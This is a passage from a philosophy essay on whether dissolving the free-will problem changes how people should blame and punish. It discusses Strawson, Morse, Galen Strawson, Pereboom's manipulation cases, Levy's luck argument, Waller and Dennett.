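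*p* is hard to find just by observing people. If those who face the most condemnation also gain the most weight, condemnation may be causing the weight gain, or people who are already gaining weight may attract more condemnation.

Fear of condemnation might also keep some thin people thin, which would count in favour of condemning. An effective drug would count against it, because Sandy could then lose weight without being hurt. Her husband's condemnation is sure to hurt her, and he offers no evidence that it will do any good, so the rule gives him little support.

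Hearing that a condition is biological may not make people kinder. Another reader of *Diseased thinking* quoted a *New York Times* article about studies of attitudes to mental illness in several countries. People who believed schizophrenia had biological causes tended to want more distance from those who had it. If the belief causes the desire for distance, the doctor's way of defending Sandy could do her some harm too.

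### Blaming the blameless

The main objection to the rule is that it would allow blaming people who have done nothing wrong, if blaming them worked. Suppose that publicly shaming 1,000 lung-cancer patients who had never smoked would frighten 70 smokers into quitting. With the same invented numbers, the shaming would do 2,000 units of harm and 2,100 units of good. Alexander's summary allows blame when it is the most useful way of "curing or preventing" a condition, so he can't exclude this case just by pointing out that the patients' tumours won't respond to blame.

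In other cases too, whether blame is useful differs from whether it is deserved. Campbell describes a sincere but muddle-headed man who suffers greatly for what he thinks is his duty and endangers the public in doing it. We might put pressure on him to stop while thinking him morally admirable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes the opposite case, in which someone deserves criticism but reacts badly to it, so flattery would work better. The entry objects that on a utilitarian view people deserve criticism only in the way a cracked mug does. Klampfer (2014) defends a view of this kind in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, but grants that we may have good practical reasons to express blame that we are not justified in feeling.

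Defenders can reply, as Jefferson does, that the calculation should apply to general practices and not to each act of blame. She thinks the practice of holding people responsible is justified if it makes them more sensitive to moral reasons than other practices would, even when a particular instance does no good. We judge from past conduct whether someone acted with ill will, and consider future effects only when deciding how to respond. The cancer patients showed no ill will, so there is nothing to respond to. Jefferson acknowledges that if benefits to everyone help to justify the practice, they might in principle justify blaming someone who is not responsible. She answers that in practice, blaming such a person doesn't improve anyone else's moral agency.

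The effects of public knowledge give some support to that answer. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) imagined officials with the power to have an innocent person punished whenever they judged that it would benefit society. Once citizens knew about this power, they could not tell whether a punished man had done anything wrong, and they would fear for themselves however well they behaved. Blame would have a similar problem if people knew that it fell on whoever was useful to shame. Avoiding wrongdoing would offer less protection from blame, and being blamed would reveal less about a person.

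These replies give us reason to expect that a public policy of blaming the innocent would turn out badly. They are less effective against a single case that is kept secret, and they make the patients' protection depend on how other people would react. Most people think the patients' innocence is itself the reason to leave them alone. A defender of the rule can accept that as a good habit of thought, but not as the deepest justification.

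### What deflation contributes

Alexander describes his position as that of "determinist consequentialists", and much of his argument seems to rest on consequentialism rather than determinism. His rule assumes that nobody deserves suffering for its own sake and that good effects can justify making someone suffer. Neither claim follows from an account of how people choose. Yudkowsky, who holds nearly the same view of choice, wrote that if an alien had built Lenin knowing what he would do, Lenin would still be just as much of a jerk.

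One reader of Alexander's post suggested that "basic desert skepticism" would be a better name for his view, since uncaused actions would be no better a basis for desert than caused ones, and people who aren't consequentialists can also reject desert. Another pointed out that a consequentialist could count the punishment of wrongdoers as a good outcome in itself. This only requires adding one item to the list of good outcomes, though Alexander thought it would take a rather convoluted system.

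Deflation defeats the inference from "this has a biological cause" to "this person is not to blame". If every trait has causes in the body, then finding a gene for obesity or impulsive theft can't by itself show that someone is sick rather than guilty. A retributivist can accept this as easily as Alexander can, but would then have to say which causes excuse people and why. This improves the argument, though less than a new rule for blame would.

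*Separate morality from free will* (Goetz, 2011) offers a different route to clearer moral thinking. Phil Goetz takes morality to be about which values and actions are good, and objects to philosophers such as Kant who make it depend on free will. He thinks that joining the two adds one hard problem to another, and leads people who doubt free will to conclude that they must doubt morality too. He also thinks that when people focus on blame and credit, they stop thinking about values at all, and may come to care more about the state of someone's soul, or about earning credit with God, than about what the person should do.

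If Goetz is right, people only need to set the free-will problem aside, not dissolve it, to ask whether theft is wrong or whether a health service should offer weight-loss surgery. He keeps a role for intentions because they help us predict what someone will do next. But a critic in the comments asked about a soldier who kills because of post-traumatic stress and a sadist who kills for pleasure, supposing both were equally likely to kill again. Few people would give them the same sentence. Since the risk is equal, it can't justify sentencing them differently, so anyone who defends doing so has to return to the question of what each of them deserves.

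## The case that deflation leaves moral practice as it was

P. F. Strawson would have said that people want to sentence the sadist more harshly than the traumatised soldier because the sadist's killings express contempt for the victims and the soldier's may not. People care about that difference even if both men are equally dangerous. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) argues from ordinary reactions like this one that determinism has no bearing on whether we should hold each other responsible. If Strawson was right, dissolving the free-will problem can't improve the way people blame each other, because blame never depended on solving it.

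### Optimists and pessimists

Strawson describes a dispute between optimists and pessimists. Optimists, such as Schlick, think that good effects justify blame and punishment, and that people are free enough if nobody compels them and they are not insane or ignorant of what they are doing. Pessimists reply that a wrongdoer must really deserve punishment, which requires a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists' account left out something vital, but thought they were wrong to look for it in metaphysics.

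Strawson thought both overlook how much people mind about each other's attitudes towards them. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Similarly, a benefit that someone brings you by accident is just as useful as an intended one, but you don't owe them gratitude for it. He thought such reactions rest on a demand that other people show us some goodwill. People also make this demand on behalf of others, so they feel indignation when a stranger is hurt, and they make it of themselves, so they feel guilt. This would explain why nobody holds Campbell's dog morally responsible for stealing the chops, because the theft expressed no ill will towards anyone.

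### What makes resentment go away

The shop owner might stop resenting the assistant for two different reasons. The first is that the assistant showed no ill will, perhaps because he thought the owner had asked him to take the £200 to the bank. The owner should then stop resenting him, but will still expect honesty from him tomorrow. Strawson puts pleas like "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" in this group, and philosophers now call them excuses.

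Suppose instead that the assistant took the money during a severe psychosis. He meant to take it, but the owner's resentment may still fade, because it no longer makes sense to expect of him what we expect of other adults. Philosophers call this an exemption, and it also applies to young children. Exemptions lead people towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they think about how to treat, train or manage someone. If you see a person wholly in this way, you can still fight him or talk to him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

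### Why determinism is neither

Determinism can't give everyone an excuse, because it doesn't imply that people who hurt others always do so unknowingly or for an acceptable reason. Strawson says that if people only ever hurt others in these ways, it would be because of universal goodwill rather than universal determinism. A shop assistant who steals from the till still knows that the money isn't his, even though the theft had causes.

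Strawson's first argument against a universal exemption is weaker. He says abnormality cannot be the universal condition. That is true if "abnormal" means "unlike most people", but people with dementia are exempt because of what they can't do, and in principle everybody could lose the same abilities. He gives a better argument a few pages later. We take the objective attitude towards people who live in a world of delusion, or whose purposes make no sense even to themselves, and determinism doesn't imply that everyone is like that. We also hold children more responsible as they grow up, and Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to explain this by saying their behaviour gradually becomes less determined.

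### "We cannot" and "we need not"

People can take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of a relationship. So a determinist might propose taking it towards everybody all the time. Strawson makes two replies, which are easy to confuse.

One argument is that we can't give up attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Human beings are too committed to ordinary relationships to abandon them because of a theory, and anyone who has such relationships is open to these attitudes. Strawson called the change "practically inconceivable", but allowed at the end of the essay that it might happen. He was firmer in a later passage, which McKenna and Russell quote, describing our disposition to these attitudes as "naturally secured against arguments" that they are unjustified. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the attitudes are appropriate.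 Someone may be unable to lose a fear of spiders while knowing that the spiders in the house are harmless. The claim may also hold for some attitudes and not others, since some sceptics think people could give up resentment and keep love.

The other reply is that the framework as a whole needs no outside justification. We can ask whether the owner's resentment is fair, given what the assistant knew and what state he was in. Strawson denies that there is a further question about whether human beings should have such attitudes at all. He compares them with our habit of learning from experience. We can criticise a particular inference from past to future, but nobody chose to start making such inferences, and Hume showed how hard it is to justify the habit as a whole. The claim that no outside justification is needed could be true even if the psychological claim were false. People could perhaps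 give up friendship with enough effort, but friendship would not need a justification for that reason.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because blame and punishment hurt people and an inference about tomorrow's weather doesn't. Someone who is about to suffer can fairly ask why.

Strawson adds that if we could somehow choose whether to keep these attitudes, we should decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and that the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. McGeer (2014) reads the essay as making an openly consequentialist argument as well as appealing to human nature and everyday practice. On that reading, Strawson's view is closer than it looks to that of Jefferson, who defends blame as a practice that makes people more sensitive to moral reasons.

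### The same argument in court

Stephen Morse, an American professor of law and psychology, makes a similar case about criminal law. In *The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology* (2007), he points out that prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant had free will, and defendants can't win by showing that they lacked it. Courts ask instead about intentions, rationality and compulsion.

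If the shop assistant went on trial under the rules Morse describes, the court would first ask whether he acted at all. If he emptied the till while sleepwalking, he did not, and should go free. The court would then ask what he believed and intended. If he honestly mistook the £200 for his own wages, he did not intend to steal. Even if he did intend to steal, he might have a defence if a severe mental disorder left him unable to know what he was doing or that it was wrong. He might also have one if a creditor threatened to kill him unless he took the money and a person of reasonable firmness might have given in, though a threat to smash up his car would not be enough.

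His gambling is harder to assess. Morse allows that people with strong cravings often say they couldn't help themselves, and that we may excuse some of them because they faced a hard choice. But a compulsive gambler still places bets on purpose. The court would need to know how the craving affected the assistant's reasoning, or the choice he faced, when he opened the till. His father's stealing and his own impulsiveness at age four matter only as evidence on questions like these.

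Morse gives the example of a burglar whose hypomania, a mild form of mania, gave him the energy and confidence to break in. He would not have done it without the condition, but he could still reason about what he was doing, so he has no excuse.

Morse uses the name "fundamental psycholegal error" for the belief that a cause, especially an abnormal one, is itself an excuse. If everything has causes and causes excuse, nobody is responsible for anything. But courts excuse some people and convict others, so they must be applying some other test. Morse applies this argument to *Roper v. Simmons*, a 2005 US Supreme Court case about the death penalty for murders committed at 16 or 17. Opponents of the penalty cited evidence that the adolescent brain is still developing. Morse thought this added little, because behavioural studies had already found that teenagers are more impulsive and more easily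 swayed by their peers, which are the differences that bear on responsibility.

Alexander also refused to treat biological causes as excuses, but unlike him, Morse keeps the idea that offenders deserve punishment.

### Doubts that start inside the practice

Thomas Nagel replied to Strawson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the free-will problem arises from the way people ordinarily judge blame, not from philosophers' demand for an outside justification. People already withdraw blame when they learn that something beyond a person's control explains what he did. If they keep reasoning this way as they learn more about the causes of behaviour, they start to doubt whether anyone is to blame.

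Strawson's own essay gives Nagel some support. Strawson includes people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances among those we tend to see objectively. Gary Watson discussed such a person, Robert Harris, in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. Harris murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate their hamburgers. His parents had beaten and rejected him throughout his childhood. Harris knew what he was doing, yet many people who read about his early life feel their anger waver.

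Perhaps the abuse destroyed Harris's ability to care about others, which would exempt him from blame on ordinary grounds. But readers may also be moved by the thought that he did not choose his childhood, and that they might have turned out the same way in his place. That thought also applies to the shop assistant, and even to people with kind parents, who didn't choose their childhoods either.

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, argued in *Freedom and Belief* (1986) that the reactive attitudes contain the idea that people are responsible in a very strong sense. If so, one can't appeal to the attitudes to show that this idea doesn't matter. Coren (2019), in *Freedom, Gratitude, and Resentment*, finds this view in the medieval philosopher Peter John Olivi, who held that such attitudes would be senseless if we didn't firmly believe in free will.

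Galen Strawson (2026), in *Freedom and Commitment*, suggests that our belief that we are free comes mainly from our experience of our own choices. A creature with no moral ideas could deliberate between two things it badly wanted but could not both have, and feel that the choice was entirely up to it. He adds that we might be unable to stop believing we are free and still not be free. This is a good answer to "we cannot" but a weaker one to "we need not", because P. F. Strawson could say that being responsible, in the sense that matters, only requires being a proper target of these attitudes by the standards we already use.

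### Wallace on fairness

R. Jay Wallace tried to work out those standards in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) by asking when it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand and blame them for failing to meet it.

It is unfair to blame someone who hasn't broken a moral demand, and Wallace thinks this explains excuses. If a man treads on your hand because somebody pushed him, we excuse him, according to Wallace, because he didn't choose to hurt you. That he couldn't avoid it matters only because it shows he didn't choose it. It is also unfair to make moral demands of someone who lacks the general ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, and this explains exemptions. Determinism doesn't imply that nobody ever chooses to do wrong, or that ordinary adults lack this general ability. So we can apply both principles consistently without excusing or exempting everyone.

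On this account, Harris's childhood matters only if it damaged his ability to understand and act on moral reasons. That fits much of what people say about damaged offenders, though someone who thinks "that could have been me" doesn't seem to be estimating Harris's abilities.

Wallace can also explain what is wrong with shaming the lung-cancer patients who never smoked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that theories like Smart's leave out the attitudes involved in blame, which respond to a person's past wrongdoing. A policy of influencing behaviour also considers blame's effects on other people, so shaming the patients may serve that policy even though nobody has a reason to resent them.

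The difficulty with Wallace's account is that it requires only a general ability. A fluent French speaker keeps the ability to speak French while asleep, and similarly the assistant had the ability to be honest while he was stealing. But if determinism is true, then given the state he was in, he was never going to use it. Is it fair to make someone suffer for not using an ability when he had no say in the remote causes that settled whether he would? Wallace can answer that we have never required more than the ability itself. That seems to describe accurately how people blame, but a sceptic can still call the practice unfair. Fairness may also require more for a court to send the assistant to prison than for the owner to resent him.

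### What desert adds to the legal tests

Critics of Morse make a similar complaint about the law. J G Moore, in *Criminal Responsibility and Causal Determinism*, cites judges who say criminal law does depend on free will. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in a 1978 US case that a deterministic view of conduct "is inconsistent with the underlying precepts of our criminal justice system". The House of Lords said in a 2007 English case that criminal law usually assumes free will.

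Morse (2008), in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, acknowledges that people consider free will foundational to criminal responsibility, but he thinks they often use the phrase loosely to mean rationality or the absence of compulsion. The House of Lords plausibly used it this way when deciding whether a man who prepared a syringe of heroin had caused the death of the adult who injected it. The judges contrasted informed adults of sound mind with children and people under duress. This reading is less plausible for Burger, who mentioned determinism directly.

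Moore also imagines a man called Nigel, who can't decide whether to rob banks or study law until a hypnotist secretly makes him prefer robbery. Nigel can still reason about the law and its penalties, so he seems to pass Morse's test, but Moore thinks he is clearly not free. Moore adds that Nigel would be no freer if ordinary causes had given him the same preference. Dennett answers such cases much as Yudkowsky answered Werking's alien, by saying that we judge the person unfree only because another agent controls him. But Nigel would have no more say over his preference if it came from a bad childhood instead of a hypnotist.

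The legal philosopher Michael Moore agrees with Morse that causation is no excuse, but thinks Morse's defence is incomplete. Morse describes how courts distinguish the guilty from the innocent, but a sceptic thinks the whole practice is mistaken, and answering that would take a worked-out compatibilist theory. Moore seems right. The legal tests do pick out real differences between people, as Morse says, and it makes sense to address laws to people who can understand and follow them. But it doesn't follow that those people deserve to suffer when they break the laws. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen have argued that the tests could survive while support for retribution collapsed.

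Morse, in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability* (2022), grants that the sceptics' position has no obvious internal mistake. He puts the burden of proof on them because their case for abandoning practices that developed over centuries rests on a metaphysical argument that nobody can settle. That is a good reason to be cautious about replacing the criminal law, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment.

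### Relief without reform

If Strawson and Morse are right, someone who accepts Yudkowsky's explanation is no longer puzzled by free will, and may stop worrying that their gratitude and anger rest on a mistake, but has no new reason to blame people less. As Morse says, determinism applies to everyone, so it can't show that one defendant is less guilty than another.

How much stays the same depends on whether basic desert is part of moral practice. Bock (2024), in *What's desert got to do with it?*, argues that people could discard basic desert, along with the traditional idea of free will, and still hold each other responsible much as they do now. A retributivist would consider this a large change, because it removes their main reason for punishing anyone. Strawson would probably resist it too, because he thought that people's readiness to see an offender suffer, and the offender's readiness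 to accept punishment as "his due", belong with indignation and guilt.

Strawson and Morse both accept that current practice can be criticised. Strawson wrote that psychologists had made people rightly suspicious of many particular cases of indignation, which can hide sadism or shift guilt onto somebody else. Morse opposes how some American states have abolished the insanity defence and let mentally ill defendants argue only that they lacked the required state of mind. Under this rule, a man who shoots someone he delusionally believes to be the devil is not guilty of murder, because he didn't intend to kill a human being. A court could still convict him of negligent homicide, because his belief was unreasonable. Morse thinks this is unjust because the man could not have corrected his mistake by being more careful, and a libertarian about free will could agree with him.

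## The argument that deserving blame requires ultimate control

Unlike Morse's delusional gunman, the shop assistant has no commonly recognised excuse. He knew the money wasn't his, nobody threatened him, and he could weigh reasons. The philosophers Galen Strawson, Derk Pereboom and Neil Levy accept all this and still deny that he deserves to suffer for the theft. They can also accept Yudkowsky's account of how a mind chooses and Ayer's account of what "could have done otherwise" means. They think deserving blame requires ultimate control, and neither account shows that he had it.

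### Strawson's Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his version the Basic Argument:

1. You do what you do, in the situation you are in, because of the way you are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in some crucial mental respects.
3. You cannot be ultimately responsible for the way you are.
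4. So you cannot be ultimately responsible for what you do.

Strawson defends premise 3 with a regress. Suppose the assistant once decided to become more ruthless. He must have based that decision on preferences he already had, such as admiration for his father's nerve. To be ultimately responsible for becoming ruthless, he would have to be responsible for those preferences too, so he would have to have chosen them based on still earlier preferences, and so on. The series could only start with a choice by someone who had no preferences on which to base it.

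Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. The assistant might join a support group and stop gambling. But whether he tries, and how well he succeeds, depends on what he is already like, which goes back to his genes and early experience. Random events in his brain might also change him, but he would not be responsible for those either. So the argument works whether or not determinism is true.

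Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain how strong a responsibility he has in mind. If people had this responsibility, it would at least make sense to think that some of them could justly suffer eternal torment. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, point out that someone might reject eternal torment simply because it is too much for anyone to deserve. They prefer to ask whether an all-knowing judge in an afterlife could justly treat two people even slightly differently for what they did. Strawson would still say no, because he thinks punishing people for their actions is no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour.

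### Whether control requires self-creation

A deflationist has to reject premise 2, as Strawson says. The best reason to do so is that control never meant creating oneself. A driver controls a car if it goes where she steers it, even though she didn't choose her eyesight or her patience. In the same sense, the assistant controlled whether the money left the till. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson imagines opponents who see no need for the word "ultimate" and say that a normal adult under no compulsion is fully responsible, whatever made him the adult he is.

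Strawson grants that this is true in an important sense. He also agrees that ultimate responsibility is incoherent, but says that people can believe in incoherent things. We know that there are no round squares only because we understand what a round square would be. Kant held that a man must make himself good or evil, since otherwise nobody could hold him responsible for being so. John Patten, a British education minister, thought it "self-evident" that each of us chooses, while growing up, whether to be good or bad. Strawson reports that the Basic Argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years.

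Strawson also describes evidence on the other side. In his example, you reach a shop on the evening of a holiday with your last ten-pound note, meaning to buy a cake, and somebody on the steps is collecting for Oxfam. You feel completely responsible for what you do next, and it doesn't occur to you to ask whether you created your own character. Strawson thinks this feeling is mistaken but almost impossible to shake off. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation, which undermines Strawson's case. If Hartman is right, Strawson can't establish premise 2 by appealing to what people ordinarily think.

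The example of the driver doesn't refute premise 2 either. It shows that she can control the car without having created herself, which is enough to establish that she drove it into a wall, but not that she deserves to suffer for it when her suffering would do nobody any good. Strawson considers an opponent who insists that ordinary control is enough to make punishment just, without qualification. He disagrees, but adds that "we may have reached the end of argument."

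### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom tries to advance the argument by starting with someone whom most people would not blame. De Marco and Cyr (2024) summarise his four stories about Professor Plum in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In each story, Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
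- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which leads him to the same decision.
- **Case 3:** Plum grew up in a selfish community that instilled the same tendencies in him.
- **Case 4:** Plum acquired these tendencies through ordinary causes in a deterministic world.

Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. In case 2, for example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Plum has a general ability to act on moral reasons and that his desire to kill is not irresistible. The argument then runs:

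1. Plum does not deserve blame, in the basic sense, in case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects whether he deserves it.
3. So he does not deserve blame in case 4.
4. If determinism is true, every wrongdoer is in the same position as Plum in case 4.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame in the basic sense.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of Plum's innocence in all four cases is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.

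Pereboom argues that desert depends on whether a person is the source of an action in the right way, not on whether they could have done otherwise. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes his example of Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe could decide against it only if he first paid enough attention to the moral reasons, which he is able to do. But a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would make him cheat if he paid that much attention. He never does, so the device stays idle and Joe cheats on his own. Pereboom thinks Joe is intuitively to blame, even though he could not have ended up choosing honesty. If he is right, a better analysis of "could have done otherwise" will not answer the argument about Plum.

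### Is Plum responsible after all?

Deflationists can reject premise 2 by finding a difference between two neighbouring cases (a "soft-line reply"). Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that the manipulation in case 1 prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. But Pereboom could start from case 2, where the neuroscientists finish their work before Plum has made any decisions.

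Dennett's answer to the hypnotist suggests a different soft line, on which Plum is innocent in case 2 because other agents control him. De Marco and Cyr test replies like this with the case of Natalie, a gentle woman whose values change overnight because of a strange electromagnetic storm. After waking, she deliberates and then kills her neighbour. Many people would excuse her too, although nobody manipulated her.

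A deflationist might combine the two replies. The storm replaced the values Natalie had developed over her life, though no one manipulated her. Plum in case 2 has manipulators but no earlier values for them to replace. Perhaps either being manipulated or having one's values replaced is enough to excuse someone, and neither happens to people with ordinary upbringings. This fits most people's reactions to the cases quite well, but the deflationist still has to explain why both features matter, when neither Natalie nor Plum had any say in what they became.

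Michael McKenna's *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008) rejects premise 1 instead. McKenna starts from case 4. He argues that someone with an open mind has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, so they should be undecided. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, they should also be undecided about case 1. McKenna compares manipulated people with those who change radically without having planned to, such as some new parents and religious converts. He adds that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices, so they may not be reliable when we apply them to remote-controlled brains.

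The usual complaint about this reply is that Plum seems innocent in case 1. A sceptic can also say that people who are undecided about case 4 should learn from case 1, where the causes are easier to see. In ordinary life we rarely see what led someone to be selfish, but in case 1 we know the neuroscientists did it. McKenna's supporters can answer that the button may be distorting our judgement as well as making the causes visible. The philosopher Stephen Kearns made the related argument that if the manipulation itself removes responsibility, case 1 differs from case 4. If it doesn't, critics should be able to describe a determined person who was never manipulated and still seems innocent, and Kearns thinks the examples he tried don't produce that reaction.

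McKenna's reply is the best one available, but it only leaves us undecided about whether Plum deserves blame. Patrick Todd has argued that critics of compatibilism need to show only that manipulation reduces Plum's blame, not that it makes him wholly innocent, because determinism would then reduce everyone's blame. Some compatibilists are willing to accept that conclusion, which would leave room for desert but suggest that people blame each other too much.

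### Levy's argument from luck

In *Less Blame, Less Crime?*, Levy sets determinism aside and argues from luck. He calls an event lucky for someone if it matters to them, is out of their control and was fairly unlikely. He imagines two equally skilled marksmen who aim with equal care. One hits the centre of the target, and the other misses because a bird flies into the bullet's path. The first deserves no more praise than the second, since they differ only in luck.

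Levy extends this to moral choices:

1. If luck alone explains the difference between two people, they cannot deserve different treatment.
2. When a choice is finely balanced, luck in which thoughts occur to a person can settle what they do.
3. When it is not finely balanced, that is because of the person's values and temperament, which are a matter of constitutive luck.
4. So luck alone explains why some people do wrong and others don't, and they cannot deserve different treatment for it.

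Premise 2 concerns present luck, or luck around the time of the choice. You see a $20 bill fall from a stranger's pocket and have a moment to decide whether to tell him. If you happen to notice that he is well dressed, or that his shirt reminds you of someone you dislike, you may keep quiet. A different thought might make you call out to him, and you don't control which thought comes to you in time.

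A passing thought wouldn't make most people commit murder, because their values rule it out. Premise 3 is that having such values is also luck, which Thomas Nagel called constitutive luck. A woman who stays calm when another driver cuts her off may owe this to her genes, a fairly stress-free childhood and a good moral education. She may also have worked on her temper. But if the decision to do so seemed obvious to her, it expressed the character she already had, and if it was finely balanced, present luck may have settled it. So Levy thinks shaping ourselves can only replace one kind of luck with the other.

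Dennett would reject premise 3. Clark's *Singling Out the Agent* reports that Dennett and George Sher have argued that luck evens out over the long run, so people can deserve what they get for what they have become. Skill also seems to limit luck. Levy himself says that Tiger Woods isn't lucky to sink an easy putt, because he would sink it 99 times out of 100. Perhaps an honest shop assistant who doesn't steal from the till, day after day, isn't lucky either.

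Levy would answer that skill protects people from present luck, but that they acquired the skill through constitutive luck. Bruce Waller, another sceptic, denies that luck evens out. People who start with more talent, motivation and support often use these to gain further advantages, and many who start with less never catch up. Levy similarly says that many offenders are unlucky in two ways, since poor circumstances make crime more tempting and can also weaken self-control. Waller and Levy seem to have the stronger arguments here.

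A better objection to premise 1 is that the marksmen are equally good and differ only because of a bird that has nothing to do with either of them. A thief and an honest person, however, differ in what they value, and most people think this kind of difference affects what someone deserves. The marksmen example doesn't show that the difference stops mattering once we learn how each person came by their values.

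Levy's definition of luck also makes premise 3 harder to defend. He says a trait is constitutively lucky only if it is relatively unlikely in the circumstances the person was born into. But ordinary honesty is not unlikely in a child of honest parents, and stealing may not be unlikely in the son of a thief. Levy could drop this condition and say only that people don't control how they start out, but then his argument would look much like Strawson's.

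Levy argues that theories on which people can be responsible despite bad luck aren't certain enough to justify severe punishment, because anyone who wants to harm a person needs a very strong reason. He doesn't claim to have refuted these theories. His argument would also apply to someone whom McKenna had left undecided about Plum. Morse's point about the burden of proof doesn't meet the standard Levy sets for making someone suffer because they deserve it.

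### Libertarians and the same conditional

Many libertarians agree with the sceptics about what desert requires. Let D be the claim that some people deserve blame in the basic sense, and U the claim that some people have a stronger freedom than ordinary causes could give them. Both groups accept "if D, then U", and then reason in opposite directions:

- The sceptic says U is false, so D is false.
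- The libertarian says D is true, so U is true.

Robert Kane accepts premise 2 of the Basic Argument but rejects premise 3. He thinks people shape their own characters in moments of struggle, such as when duty conflicts with desire and nothing determines which they will follow. If the assistant was torn between his debts and his conscience, his choice helped form his later character, and he can be responsible for what that character leads him to do. Strawson and Pereboom reply with versions of the luck objection, since nothing about the assistant would settle how the struggle ended.

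The libertarian C. A. Campbell rejected premise 2 instead. Strawson associates him with a picture of choice in which a self stands apart from its character and can decide against it. Strawson replies that this self must also have some nature, and that its decision will depend on that nature.

Van Inwagen holds that people cannot be morally responsible without free will, which he thinks determinism would rule out. In Lake's symposium on *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, Caruso quotes him as saying that to deny free will is to deny "the existence of moral responsibility, which would be absurd". He therefore rejects determinism, even though he finds free will mysterious. He also says that if science gave compelling reasons to believe in determinism, we should become compatibilists. So he is more confident that people are responsible than in his own Consequence Argument. Giving up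 an argument because its conclusion is incredible can be reasonable, but it will not persuade anyone who finds the conclusion believable.

A deflationist can't follow Kane or van Inwagen in accepting a stronger freedom, because deflation explains that freedom away or does without it. Someone who agrees with Hobbes that it is absurd to will one's own will, and also accepts that deserving blame requires ultimate control, has to conclude that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense. Deflationists who want to keep basic desert therefore need to show that it doesn't require ultimate control.

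### Free will without desert

Waller accepts a deflated free will but still rejects desert. He thinks free will evolved long before humans did. An animal looking for food needs to explore different options and have enough control to use a good source when it finds one. It sticks to a reliable source and tries other places when the food runs low. Humans have a more elaborate version of this ability. None of this requires miracles or choices that are independent of one's character and surroundings.

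Waller thinks it is unfair to punish people for "their bad luck in being misshapen", though he accepts that they can take charge of their own lives and that this is valuable. For instance, someone can take responsibility for organising a conference without deserving to suffer if it fails, even if it fails because they were lazy.

P. F. Strawson argued that determinism doesn't put everyone in the position of people whom we excuse or exempt. Waller agrees and says he isn't trying to extend excuses to everyone. Even if the shop assistant is sane, competent and strong-willed, Waller would think it unfair to treat him as deserving punishment. He believes people are so sure that the assistant does deserve it mainly because, like rats and chimpanzees, they have a powerful urge to strike back when something harms them. This might explain van Inwagen's confidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong,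 since an urge that evolved for other reasons can sometimes be directed at people who do deserve punishment.

Caruso and Morris agree with Waller about desert but don't think he should call the animal abilities he describes "free will". Almost nobody in the debate denies that people have these abilities, which Caruso and Morris suggest calling "behavioural variability". In their view, the philosophical dispute is about whether such abilities can justify praise, blame and punishment as payback, without appeal to good results. If it were only about useful punishment, sceptics and compatibilists would have little to argue about, since most sceptics accept that the state may restrain or deter offenders. Caruso and Morris therefore say that Dennett, who defends punishment by its results, agrees in substance with the sceptics.

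Waller replies that free will matters for other reasons. Care home residents can suffer badly if the staff decide when they get up and when and with whom they eat. Giving residents more control could improve their lives, whether or not anybody ever deserves blame.

To test whether ordinary abilities are enough for desert, Caruso and Morris imagine two deterministic universes. In one, Maya thinks about stealing a car and does it. In the other, Marina thinks about it and decides not to. Each satisfies the conditions that Hume, Wallace and other compatibilists have proposed, and each would have done what the other did if the starting conditions of their universes had been swapped. Caruso and Morris think it would be unfair for the afterlife judge, who created neither of them, to treat Maya any worse than Marina.

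Compatibilists may not share that reaction, because Maya did decide to steal, and that she would have been honest in a different universe doesn't change what she did. But they would still have to explain why her decision makes it just for the judge to treat her worse when doing so can't protect or improve anybody.

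## Accounts that rebuild desert without ultimate control

Some deflationists think it doesn't matter how the afterlife judge should treat Maya and Marina. They see desert as part of the arrangements living people make with each other, so they don't expect it to apply after those arrangements end. On this view, the shop assistant can deserve his punishment without having created himself, much as a footballer can deserve a red card.

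### Dennett and the price of freedom

*Just Deserts*, a book-length debate between Dennett and Caruso from 2021, begins with a disagreement about control. Caruso says that factors beyond our control ultimately produce what we do and the way we are. Dennett replies that causing something is different from controlling it. To control a person, the past would have to monitor what he did and adjust its interventions, which it can't do. A roughly normal childhood makes him into an adult who can control himself. He was lucky to become one and wasn't responsible for it, but Dennett thinks other people may now hold him responsible for what he does.

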